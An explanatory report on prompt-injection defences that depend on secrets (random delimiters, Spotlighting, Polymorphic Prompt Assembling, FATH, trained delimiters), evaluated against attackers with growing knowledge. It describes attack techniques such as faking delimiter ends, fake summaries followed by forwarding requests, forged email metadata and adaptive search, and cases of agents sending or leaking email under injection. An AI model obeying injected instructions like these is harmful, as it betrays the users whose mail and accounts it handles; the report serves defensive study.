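# Prompt injection defences that rely on a secret, and why they fail when the attacker's knowledge is unbounded

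## Prompt injection, secrets and what the attacker is assumed to know

Prompt injection is an attack on software, such as ChatGPT, that is built around a large language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instruction instead of the user's or the developer's. The name dates from 2022, and OWASP, a foundation that publishes rankings of software risks, puts prompt injection first on its list for language model applications. Some of the defences that researchers have proposed work only while the attacker does not know a secret, which may be a random string, the wording of a hidden test, or the fact that a test takes place. Whether a defence can safely rely on a secret depends on the kind of secret and on how much the attacker knows.

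### One stream of tokens

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words converted into numbers. *Prompt Fencing* (2025), a proposal for marking prompts cryptographically, describes how the model processes them. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The model's attention layers relate the prompt's tokens to one another, and the model then predicts which token is most likely to come next.

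An email assistant builds its prompt by joining the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the emails. Applications usually put separators between these parts. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) describes a layout with one fixed string before the instruction and another before the data. The separators are also tokens, and although training can make a model likely to treat the text after the data separator as data, no mechanism stops a sentence in that text from affecting the output as an instruction would. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) points out that the model has to infer which sentences are instructions. An attacker can write a sentence that makes it infer wrongly.

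Databases have largely solved a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the data, so that the database engine cannot interpret the data as a command, whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model only ever predicts the next token. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) has since proved that perfect prevention is impossible in a model that represents instructions and data in the same way and has no enforced separation between them.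 The theorem does not rule out defences that make successful attacks rare, or restrictions imposed outside the model.

An injection is direct when the attacker is the person typing to the model, and indirect when it arrives in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. An attacker like this needs no access to the system. Here, "untrusted text" means any text in the model's input that an attacker could have written, which for an email assistant includes nearly every message from outside.

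### The inbox

A user asks an assistant to summarise the ten emails in her inbox, one of which was written by an attacker. The assistant is a language model with two tools, one that reads emails and one that sends them. Each tool is a function that the model calls by writing a request in a set format, which ordinary software then carries out. The attacker wants the assistant to send the contents of another email to an outside address. He has no password or account on the system, but he knows the user's email address, which is enough to put text in front of the model.

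The example follows a real contest. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public challenge in which 839 participants made 461,640 attempts against a simulated email assistant. On the easier levels, the simulated user asked for a summary of the two or ten most recent emails, one of which came from the participant. Participants won if the defence did not catch their email and the assistant called its sending tool with the right recipient and content.

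Without the sending tool, the worst the malicious email can do is spoil the summary. With it, the email could do anything the attacker could do with the tool himself, and David C suggests that designers assess the harm on that basis. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates one such outcome in the company's own browser agent. A user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email while working on it and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analyse a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. One email could make Copilot leak a company's internal data without a click from anyone, until Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent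 Systems* (2026), and reported no known exploitation against customers.

The usual measure of such attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. This is fairly easy to measure for the inbox, because a program can check whether the email went out. Rando, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* why it is much harder when the attacker's goal is "harmful" text, which somebody has to judge. Even for the inbox, the rate depends on what counts as an attempt. If a defence stops 99 of every 100 malicious emails, the attack success rate per email is 1%. But an attacker who sends 100 different emails, each with an independent 1% chance of success, gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Papers report both kinds of figure.

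### What a defence can keep secret

A secret-dependent defence is one whose claimed security requires that the attacker not know some value, wording or procedure.

The value is typically a random string. Before passing the emails to the model, the application generates this string, places it at the start and end of each email, and tells the model that everything in between is data. An attacker who knew the string could include it in his own email to fake the end of the data.

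A secret wording is the text of a hidden prompt or test. For example, the application might first give each email to another model with a test question, chosen so that an injection in the email will change the answer. An attacker who has read the question can try to write an injection that doesn't change the answer but still works on the assistant.

A defence that uses a secret procedure depends on the attacker not finding out that a certain check exists. Suppose the application runs the assistant twice, the second time without the user's real request, and compares what the assistant tries to do. The comparison will probably expose a malicious email written for an assistant that runs once. An attacker who knows about the second run can write an instruction that applies only in the first run.

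Actual defences often combine these, for instance by putting a random key inside a fixed test question. It still helps to distinguish them, because some are much harder to replace than others. Software can generate a new random string for every request, but someone has to write new wording and check that the test still works. Once a procedure becomes known, it can only be replaced by a different defence.

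The secrets discussed here are part of a defence, unlike those a system merely stores, such as a password or a customer's account number. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) studies stored secrets. The researchers planted a secret string in the system prompt, and the attacker won when the exact string appeared in a reply. When a stored secret leaks, the leak itself is the loss. If the inbox attacker learns the random string around the emails, the user has lost nothing yet, and the string is useful to the attacker only because it may help the next email get through. A defence's secret that sits in the prompt can, however, leak by the same route as a password.

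### What the attacker knows

This report distinguishes three attackers by what they know. The ignorant attacker knows nothing about the defence and writes his email as if the assistant were unprotected. The design-aware attacker knows how the defence works but not the secret value used in the current request. For example, he may have read the source code and know that random strings surround each email, but not know what those strings are. The all-knowing attacker knows the secret value too, and this is what "unbounded knowledge" means.

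His power remains limited. He can write an email and nothing else; he cannot edit the system prompt, the user's request or the application's code. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, draws the line in the same place, with an attacker who may know the model, the defence and its exact settings but who controls only the content that tools return. (Rando and colleagues use "unbounded" in another sense, for attackers who may submit any input they like. In that sense every attacker here is unbounded, give or take the length of an email.)

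The division has a precedent in image recognition research. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting doctored images against zero-knowledge, limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge adversaries, a scheme they took from earlier work by Biggio and colleagues. They noted that if the attacker with perfect knowledge fails, the attacker with limited knowledge will fail too, so the limited-knowledge case is worth testing only when the zero-knowledge attacker has failed and the perfect-knowledge attacker has succeeded. Defences that depend on a secret meet both conditions.

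Two years later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) were much harsher about the weakest case in their guide to such experiments, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and they record that the 2017 authors regret not having made this explicit. Some papers still study such attackers. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a defence against users who try to extract forbidden content, distinguishes attackers who don't know about the defence, who know about it, and who know its exact rule, but tests only the first kind. *DefenseComposer* (2026) uses fixed attacks for its main comparison but also includes attacks designed with knowledge of the defences and their order. The LLMail-Inject contestants were close to pure design-aware attackers, because the organisers pointed them to public descriptions of each defence but withheld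 the system prompt, the exact delimiters and the names of the tools. At the other extreme, Russinovich gives the attacker the deployed values to find out whether any of the defence's strength comes from secrecy.

The three kinds of secret differ in whether a design-aware attacker knows them. By definition, this attacker does not know a random value, but does know a secret procedure, because the procedure is the design. If nothing else is secret, the attacker already knows everything. Secret wording may or may not be known. A test question printed in a paper or shipped in a product is part of the design, whereas one that the application draws afresh from a large pool is more like a random value.

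### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers settled long ago that a designer should plan for an attacker who knows how the system works but not its key. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it, and the third was that correspondents should be able to change their keys easily. Claude Shannon later expressed the assumption as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern statement, that the security of a cipher system "must lie in the choice of its keys only" and that designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge.

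Kerckhoffs's principle therefore allows a secret. It requires security against an attacker who knows the design, but not against one who knows everything. No ordinary cipher offers the latter, since anyone who holds the key can read the message. A random marker is thus compatible with the principle even though it fails once the attacker has it. The principle does rule out a defence that depends on nobody finding out about a second run.

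Carlini and colleagues applied the rule to machine learning and set two conditions for a legitimate secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. Randomness drawn fresh for each input can qualify. Their counterexample is a single fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output of a classifier. The attacker recovers the vector by subtracting the output he expected from the output he sees.

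A defence can meet these conditions and still be weak. An attacker who lacks the key to a good cipher can do little except guess, but one facing a marker around an email may not need to guess the marker if the model will follow an instruction placed well inside the marked text. Only experiments can show how often the model does this.

### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments on twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, released the study in October 2025, and it went on to the USENIX Security 2026 conference. Three of the defences rely on how the developer words or arranges the prompt, three on extra training of the model, and four on a separate classifier that screens text. The remaining two, DataSentinel and MELON, try to detect injections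 using something the attacker supposedly does not know. Nasr and colleagues call these "secret-knowledge defenses". Two of the twelve address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden material out of the model, and so have little to do with the inbox.

All the attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attacker designs or optimises them against the particular defence, and all ran the same loop: propose a text, score the result, keep the best candidates, revise. The gradient attack uses the model's internals to work out which token changes would help, and the researchers used it on only one defence, which was against jailbreaks. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes candidate texts and is rewarded in training for those that score well; it had five tries per session and 32 sessions for each case. In the search attack, a language model rewrites earlier attempts,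 producing eight new candidates at a time, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The human attacks came from an online contest with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. The researchers gave the automated attacks ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, however much computation that took. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the twelve defences, though most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

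The attackers in the study differed in what they knew about the defences. The reinforcement-learning attacker was design-aware, because it received the methods section of each defence's paper. Nobody told the contestants that a defence might be present, but they could learn from the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which they saw after every attempt. The search ran against MELON both without any description of the defence and with full knowledge of its paper and code.

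The rates also can't be compared across defences, as Nasr and colleagues warn, because they mostly tested each defence on the benchmark its original paper had used. They tested MELON on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent has tools and an attack succeeds if the agent takes a harmful action. They tested DataSentinel on text-classification tasks with no tools, where an attack succeeds if the model performs a different classification from the one the user requested. For StruQ, one of the defences based on training, the attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase.

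The search and the contest also measured success differently. A search succeeded on a scenario if any of its 800 queries worked, while the contest's success rates are the percentage of all submissions, many of them from beginners, that worked. Of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the contestants together broke all of them and the search broke 69%, but the contest's tables show mostly single-digit success rates against defended models.

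## Random markers around untrusted text

The simplest way to show a model where untrusted text begins and ends is to put a delimiter, such as a row of three backticks, on each side of it. A 2023 course on ChatGPT, which Isa Fulford and Andrew Ng presented in partnership with OpenAI, recommended this to help prevent prompt injection. In the course's example, the developer asked for a summary of a delimited passage that included an instruction to write a poem instead, and the model summarised the passage.

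Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection*, pointed out that an attacker can type the delimiter too and so fake the end of the data. He thought this looked easy to prevent, either by deleting delimiters from incoming text or by generating random ones each time so that nobody could guess them. But he also got the model to write a poem with an input that contained no delimiter. The input supplied a short summary, as if the model had already finished its task, and then asked for the poem.

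The main objection to random markers is older than most of the published designs that use them. Salesforce's *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching*, a guidance page for developers, still recommends them, with a new string from a secure random source for every call to the model. In the inbox example, these markers would stop a design-aware attacker from faking the end of his email. He could still copy Willison's approach and write a made-up summary of the ten messages, followed by a request to forward one of them.

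### Spotlighting

Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) developed the idea further in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, which describes three ways of making untrusted text recognisable to the model. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text. Datamarking puts a marker between all the words, for instance by replacing every space, so that every sentence contains one. Encoding converts the whole text into another notation, such as base64, and relies on the model to decode it. In each case the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey any instructions in the text.

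The researchers tested these methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. Without Spotlighting, the attack succeeded on GPT-3.5-Turbo in roughly 50–60% of summaries. Delimiters halved this rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to 0.0%. When the task was answering questions about a document, the attack success rate with datamarking was 8.0% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1.0% on GPT-4. However, encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at its ordinary tasks, because it had to decode the text first.

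These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 and the attacks were variations on one theme that nobody had adapted to the defence. The scoring also favoured the defence, since an attack counted only if the keyword replaced the summary altogether. Hines and colleagues saw the same trends with a looser measure. That measure is more relevant to an assistant with tools, which can summarise the inbox correctly and also send the email the attacker asked for.

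Their advice about secrecy has held up better. They advise against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the system prompt can copy the markers, and they tell defenders to assume that the entire system prompt has leaked. For datamarking, they recommend a new random marker for each call. If the marker has k characters, each drawn from a set of N, a single guess is right with probability 1/N^k. With five characters drawn from a set of 30, that is about one in 24 million. They also recommend varying where the markers go, because an attacker could otherwise avoid them by writing without spaces.

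Hines and colleagues set a higher standard for encoding, which should hold even against an attacker with perfect knowledge of the transformation. ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along, fails because the attacker can apply it to his instruction beforehand, and the application's encoding then turns the instruction back into plain English. They prefer base64, which they call one-way. Anyone can decode base64, so the term is not strictly accurate, but an attacker would struggle to write an ordinary email whose base64 form reads as an English instruction.

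The figure of 1/N^k applies only to attackers who try to forge the marker. It doesn't measure how often the model will obey an instruction that makes no attempt to forge it.

### Polymorphic Prompt Assembling

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, include both kinds of attack in their calculation. Their defence, Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA), keeps a list of separator pairs and a list of system-prompt templates. For each request, the software takes these steps:

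1. It picks one pair at random from the n pairs on the list. A pair consists of a start separator and an end separator.
2. It puts the start separator before the untrusted input and the end separator after it.
3. It picks a system-prompt template at random.
4. It writes the chosen separators into the template, so that the instructions name the boundary the model will see.
5. It joins the completed system prompt to the wrapped input and sends the result to the model.

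Suppose the attacker knows the method and the whole list, but not which pair the software has picked for his email. He guesses one pair and writes his attack around it. With probability 1/n the guess is right, and Wang and colleagues assume that the attack then always succeeds. With probability (n − 1)/n it is wrong, but the model may follow the instruction anyway. Call the probability of this p, the residual breach rate, averaged over the separators. Adding the two cases gives the total probability of a breach:

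P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n)p

This is the same as P = p + (1 − p)/n. Only the second term depends on n, so a longer list cannot bring P below p. Wang and colleagues ended up with 84 separators and an average p of at most 5%. If p is exactly 5%, the breach probability is about 6.1% with 84 separators and about 5.1% with 1,000. With the 2^96 separators that a random 96-bit string allows, it is 5% to more than 25 decimal places, so one email in twenty still succeeds. If the attempts are independent, an attacker needs only 14 emails for a better than even chance of a breach.

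Wang and colleagues' own examples can give a rosier impression. They calculate 5.95% for 100 separators with p at 5%, and 1.099% for 1,000 separators with p at 1%. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the assumed fall in p. (Their formula for an attacker who doesn't know the list also contains a slip. It drops the 1/n for a correct guess but keeps the factor (n − 1)/n, so a list with one separator would appear to be unbreakable. If the attacker cannot guess right, the probability is simply p.)

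The formula overstates the security of a short list in one respect, because it assumes the attacker gets only one guess per email. The list of 84 is in a public code repository, and an attacker could fit all 84 end separators into one email. Only an experiment could show whether a model would be fooled by 84 endings in a row. But no email could hold 2^96 of them, which is a good reason to prefer long random strings to a list.

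The value of p depends on how clearly the separator stands out to the model, which an attacker who knew the separator would not change. Wang and colleagues tested 100 handmade separators against variants of their 20 strongest attacks and kept the 20 that let through less than 20% of the attacks. A language model then produced variations on these separators over several rounds, and the researchers again kept the best. Separators of ten or more characters did better than short ones, and explicit labels such as BEGIN helped. Emoji separators never got p below 10%.

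The wording of the system prompt mattered even more. In a test on GPT-3.5 that held the separator list constant, attacks succeeded 21% of the time with the best of five templates and 95% of the time with the worst.

In the main evaluation, Wang and colleagues tried 1,200 attacks from 12 known families five times each. Attacks succeeded most often on Llama-3.3-70B, at 8.17% overall, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 4.28%, while both GPT models stayed below 2%. On Llama, the rate ranged from 0% for attacks that append a random-looking suffix to 33.4% for attacks that ask the model to play a role. An attacker who can choose the method will choose role play, so the average is the wrong value of p for that attacker.

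### A fresh separator for every request

Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, replaced the list with separators that the software generates for each request. Liu was also one of PPA's original designers. The software combines the time, a session identifier and 16 random bytes, then hashes them with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a fixed-length string of digits. It keeps 24 hexadecimal digits (96 bits) and places them next to the word BEGIN or END between rows of equals signs. The calculation uses no secret key, unlike the authentication tags in the next section, though Dorzhiev and Liu recommend adding one.

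They compared the two versions with attacks written in advance. The first three rows below come from 100 trials per version and the others from 30. The leak rate is the share of replies in which the model repeated a separator.

| Attack | Model | Success, list of 84 | Success, fresh separators | Leak rate, list | Leak rate, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling plus urgency | Llama-3.3-70B | 88% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
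| Altered spelling plus urgency | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Manipulated context | Llama-3.3-70B | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction split into parts | Llama-3.3-70B | 87% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Several methods combined | Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Invented boundary markers | Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Request to repeat the boundary | Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

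The fall from 88% to 38% on Llama is too large to be chance, because the 95% confidence intervals (80–93% and 29–48%) are far apart. On DeepSeek, the intervals overlap, and the difference is not significant.

The better secret can hardly explain the fall on Llama. A secret helps against an attacker who would otherwise have used it, but this attack did not use it and relied instead on a fixed template, written before the test, with odd spelling and an urgent tone. Neither model leaked a separator in any of the 600 trials behind the first three rows, so an attacker had nothing to learn and exploit. The old version reused some separators, but this could not have affected the model, which handled each request separately and had no record of earlier separators.

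The separator's appearance did change. Every fresh separator had a label, a long string of digits and a conspicuous border, whereas the list contained a mixture of designs, some better than others. Wang and colleagues had already found that such features affect p. A fairer test would add a third version with one separator in the new format, the same for every request and known to the attacker. If the old attack also succeeded 38% of the time against that version, the improvement would be due to formatting. Dorzhiev and Liu did not run this comparison, so formatting is only the most likely explanation.

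The experiment also gives a measured value of p for the formula. An attacker has almost no chance of guessing a 96-bit string, so p is about 38% for this attack on Llama. Wang and colleagues had estimated 5% using other attacks.

Fresh separators have a clear advantage after a leak because they are useless once the request is over, whereas a separator leaked from the list can still be used in later requests. Llama repeated the boundary every time in both versions when an attack told it outright to do so. With the attack that used invented boundary markers, 47% of replies revealed a separator when it came from the list, and none did when it was fresh. Dorzhiev and Liu attribute this difference to the fresh strings matching nothing in the attack's text. But that attack never got the model to follow its instruction in either version, so stopping the leak prevented no immediate breach.

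### Spotlighting under adaptive attack

Neither PPA nor its successor faced an attacker who kept revising his text against the defence. Spotlighting did, as one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked in 2025. Their headline figures are an attack success rate as low as 1% under the fixed attacks that come with AgentDojo, and above 95% under adaptive search. Participants in the contest also produced 265 successful attacks. The results by model, on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, are more informative:

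| Model | Fixed attack, no defence | Fixed attack, Spotlighting | Search, no defence | Search, Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |

The 1% is for MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, which let through only 5% without any marker. On Gemini and ordinary Llama, Spotlighting made little difference even to the fixed attack. GPT-5 Mini is an exception in the search results. Its rate fell from 75% to 47%, but Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger search budget would break that model too. On the other three models, Spotlighting barely slowed the attacker. The median number of queries before the first success rose from 13 to 14 on Gemini and did not change on Llama or MetaSecAlign.

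This test arguably used Spotlighting's weakest form. The version in AgentDojo, as *RAISED* (2026) describes it, puts fixed angle-quote marks around each tool response, although Hines and colleagues had themselves advised against fixed delimiters. A random marker would have stopped attacks that worked by faking the end of the data, but the examples that Nasr and colleagues published don't do that. One presents the attacker's email as a notification that the assistant has to send before it may answer the user. Another describes a list of participants as a reference that the assistant can expand only by emailing a certain address. Both give the model a reason to think that the attacker's action is part of the user's task.

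Nasr and colleagues also found no measurable difference between the types of attack that succeeded against prompt-based defences such as Spotlighting and those that succeeded without them. If attackers had mainly succeeded by breaking out of the marked region, the successful attacks on protected models should have looked different. The contest results are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. With Spotlighting, a larger share of submissions succeeded on four of six model configurations and a smaller share on two. On Gemini-2.5 Flash, the share was 28.8% without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. The submissions differed between the two conditions, so these figures don't show that the markers helped the attackers.

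Later tests with fixed delimiters give similar results. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), delimiters reduced the success rate of a standard AgentDojo attack from 26.5% to 23.3% on gpt-oss-120b and from 29.8% to 25.1% on Qwen3-32B. The reduction was larger on Llama-3.1-70B, from 22.2% to 13.2%. Russinovich tried 24 wordings on each of 18 test cases in which the attacker wanted to alter the details of a tool call. On the looser of two scoring rules, delimiters lowered the average success rate per attempt from 71% to 60%, but at least one wording still succeeded in every case. Even this ordinary search for better wordings sometimes revealed the delimiters, which appeared in 12 of the model's 432 completions.

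Datamarking alters the attacker's text instead of just surrounding it. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a version that inserted a special control token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body, and told the model to distrust text containing it. They intended the token as a warning, but when they varied the settings, they found that it worked mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens. A word that the model would normally read as one or two tokens was split into unfamiliar pieces, which made the model less likely to recognise the instruction.

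Shi and colleagues expect the defence to do poorly in Chinese or Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word and so survives when the application cuts up the text. An attacker can also search for text that still works after it is cut up, by trying candidates on the protected system. He does not need to know the control token to do this, because the application inserts it into his text.

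The researchers tested this on Gemini 2.0, in a scenario where the attacker wanted the user's passport number written into a shared calendar event. They used three automated attacks: Actor Critic and TAP, which write instructions in ordinary language, and Beam Search, which adds a suffix of random-looking tokens. Against the unprotected model, the attacks succeeded 97%, 100% and 99% of the time, respectively. When the researchers reused texts optimised on the unprotected model against Spotlighting, the rates fell to 18%, 75% and 13%. When they optimised the texts with Spotlighting in place, the rates were 82%, 82% and 65%. Spotlighting still blocked some attacks, but most of its apparent strength came from testing it with attacks that weren't optimised against it.

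### A model is not a parser

The PPA formula treats a guess as either right or wrong. That suits a parser, the part of a program that splits input at exact delimiters, because a parser treats a nearly correct delimiter as ordinary text. A language model can mistake one for the real delimiter. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. They put imitation punctuation from JSON, a common format for structured data, in the body of an email so that the model would see a second email, apparently from someone the user trusted. The attack succeeded 31–43% of the time across six models, even when the imitation contained errors that any JSON parser would catch, such as a stray backslash before each quotation mark. A similar attack using web pages succeeded 33–100% of the time.

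JSON punctuation is far more familiar to a model than a random string, so these rates do not carry over directly to random markers. But if a model sometimes accepts a marker that only resembles the right one, some of the wrong guesses in the formula will succeed for that reason. Those successes are included in p, and a longer string may not prevent them.

The same attack shows a limit of markers that enclose a whole tool response. The response contains both the sender's address, which the email service supplies, and the body, which the attacker writes. A model could treat everything inside the markers as data and still accept the forged sender as real. Choi and colleagues found that strong agent defences held the success rate of ordinary injected instructions to at most 0.7%, while attacks with forged data succeeded up to 50% of the time.

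*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a more general reason, with a computer-checked proof, why marking cannot guarantee anything by itself. If a marking scheme never turns two different texts into the same marked text, the marked version still contains all the information in the original, so a worst-case model could undo the marking and obey whatever instructions it found. Real models are not worst cases, and markers do sometimes help, but that protection comes from how a particular model behaves. The proof holds whether or not the attacker knows the marker.

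### Delimiters the attacker may know

If p depends on how the model responds to a marker, one can try to improve that response instead of keeping the marker secret. In *LTBD*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this with what they call learnable trust-boundary delimiters. They add four tokens to the model's vocabulary to mark the beginning and end of the trusted instruction and of the untrusted data. Training adjusts only the four vectors that represent these tokens.

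The training set has about 51,000 examples. Half are left clean, and those in the other half that include external data receive an injection. The researchers first record the original model's answer to the clean version of each example. Training then makes that answer more probable, even when the data contains an injection. A second term in the training objective applies only to the attacked examples. It trains the delimiters to make the clean answer more probable relative to the answer the original model gave when the injection misled it.

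The position of the tokens mattered. On Llama-3.1-8B, four trained tokens at the very start of the prompt left an attack success rate of 23.1% on AlpacaFarm, a set of text tasks. With four tokens trained on the same objective but placed at the boundaries, the rate was 0.48%.

Zhao and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the delimiters and the prompt's structure. They wrote five forgeries by hand that imitate the delimiters to close the data region, open a false instruction region, or do both. On Qwen2.5-7B the most successful forgery worked 0.48% of the time, compared with 0% for plain injections, and none of the other three models had a higher worst case. The researchers argue that forgeries mostly fail because the protection lies in the trained vectors, so typing a delimiter's name does not reproduce its effect. This requires the application to treat the typed name as ordinary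 text and never convert it into the real token, which conventional software can ensure.

This is better evidence than a low success rate against an ignorant attacker, but the test was narrow. The training examples included the five forgeries used in the test. Zhao and colleagues report no attacks optimised against the finished delimiters by search, reinforcement learning or gradients, although an attacker with full knowledge of these open models could use all three methods. The tasks involved only text, without tools. Even among the fixed attacks, one result was weaker, at 12.7% for Qwen2.5-7B on the CyberSecEval2 benchmark.

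The results for StruQ, an earlier defence that trains the whole model to respect separators, are a reason to wait for those attacks. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the fully trained version of StruQ also scored 0% on AlpacaFarm with all four models. But when Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against StruQ, the attacker succeeded in every case they tried, mostly with text disguised as a system-level instruction.

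## Authentication tags that the model is asked to respect

A random marker shows the model where the emails begin and end, but no software checks whether the model uses it. *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from the one behind PPA, adds such a check. The model has to write its answer to the user under a secret tag, and a program discards everything else. The tags come from HMAC, a standard cryptographic function. HMAC gives a strong guarantee, which makes the defence look much stronger than a random marker, but the guarantee doesn't cover everything FATH needs.

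### What a message authentication code proves

A message authentication code is a short string that lets a receiver check that a message came from someone with the right key and that nobody has changed the message since. The sender and receiver share the key and keep it secret. The sender computes the code from the key and the message and sends both the message and the code. The receiver repeats the computation on the message that arrives and checks that the two codes match.

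HMAC, which Mihir Bellare, Ran Canetti and Hugo Krawczyk published in 1996, makes such a code out of an ordinary hash function H, for instance SHA-256. For a key K and a message m, the code is

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here K is the key, sized to the hash function's block length, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and ipad and opad are fixed constants. The inner hash mixes the key with the message, and the outer hash mixes the key with the result. Everything except K is public, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires.

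An attacker without the key can collect any number of messages with their codes and still have no practical way to compute the code for a new message. A guess at a 32-bit code has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right. The attacker can also resend an old message with its code, so many protocols include a time or serial number in the message. Because both parties hold the same key, a code cannot prove to an outsider which of them made it. A digital signature provides that proof because only the signer holds the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

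Cryptographers usually assume an even stronger attacker, who can choose messages and have the key holder authenticate them. He wins only if he then produces a valid code for a message he never submitted. Persuading the key holder to authenticate a harmful message doesn't count as a forgery, and HMAC doesn't protect against it.

### Five tags per request

For each request, FATH uses HMAC to generate five new tags from information that changes with the state of the application. In the published examples, each tag is eight hexadecimal digits long, or 32 bits. Two tags mark the input and three mark the output. With the inbox, the defence would work like this:

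1. The application puts the user's request for a summary between a pair of first tags.
2. It puts the ten emails, including the attacker's, between a pair of second tags.
3. It adds a policy, which tells the model that the text between the second tags has no authority and that the model must check it for instructions.
4. The model reports whether it found any instructions and writes its reasoning between the third tags.
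5. It writes the summary between the fourth tags. Anything else, such as a response to the attacker's instruction, goes between the fifth tags.
6. A parser extracts the text between the fourth tags and discards the rest.

The prompt also contains worked examples, some with an injection and some without, which the application selects for their similarity to the user's request. If the assistant can send emails, the parser must treat tool calls the same way and pass on only those that the model put between the fourth tags.

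Wang, Wu and colleagues included the fifth tag because they saw that, in earlier defences, a prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in the emails competes with an email telling the model to ignore the prompt. FATH lets the model respond to both and then separates the responses.

Unlike a model, the parser accepts only an exact match. If the attacker writes a fake answer between invented tags and the model copies both the answer and the tags into its reply, the parser will discard them.

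### FATH under attack

The original experiments used GPT-3.5 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, so their results are dated. The attacker tried to make the model repeat a web address, answer an unrelated question or classify a piece of text, with 100 user requests for each task. The fixed attack in the table combines several well-known tricks. In the adaptive attack, the attacker knew the defence's design, invented his own tags and asked the model to put his answer in the authorised section.

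| Model and defence | Attack | Web address | Question | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no defence | Fixed | 61% | 70% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5, FATH | Fixed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, FATH | Adaptive | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3, no defence | Fixed | 60% | 98% | 72% |
| Llama 3, FATH | Fixed | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3, FATH | Adaptive | 26% | 34% | 31% |

Knowing the design therefore raised the attack's success rate on Llama 3 from almost nothing to about 30%, even though the attacker never learned a tag. But on InjecAgent, a set of 510 simulated cases in which an injected instruction is meant to trigger a harmful tool call, both the fixed and the adaptive attack had a 0% success rate against both models. The defence also lowered the quality of answers to clean requests. When GPT-3.5 graded these answers out of ten, Llama 3's average fell from 8.31 to 6.73 and GPT-3.5's own from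 7.94 to 6.91.

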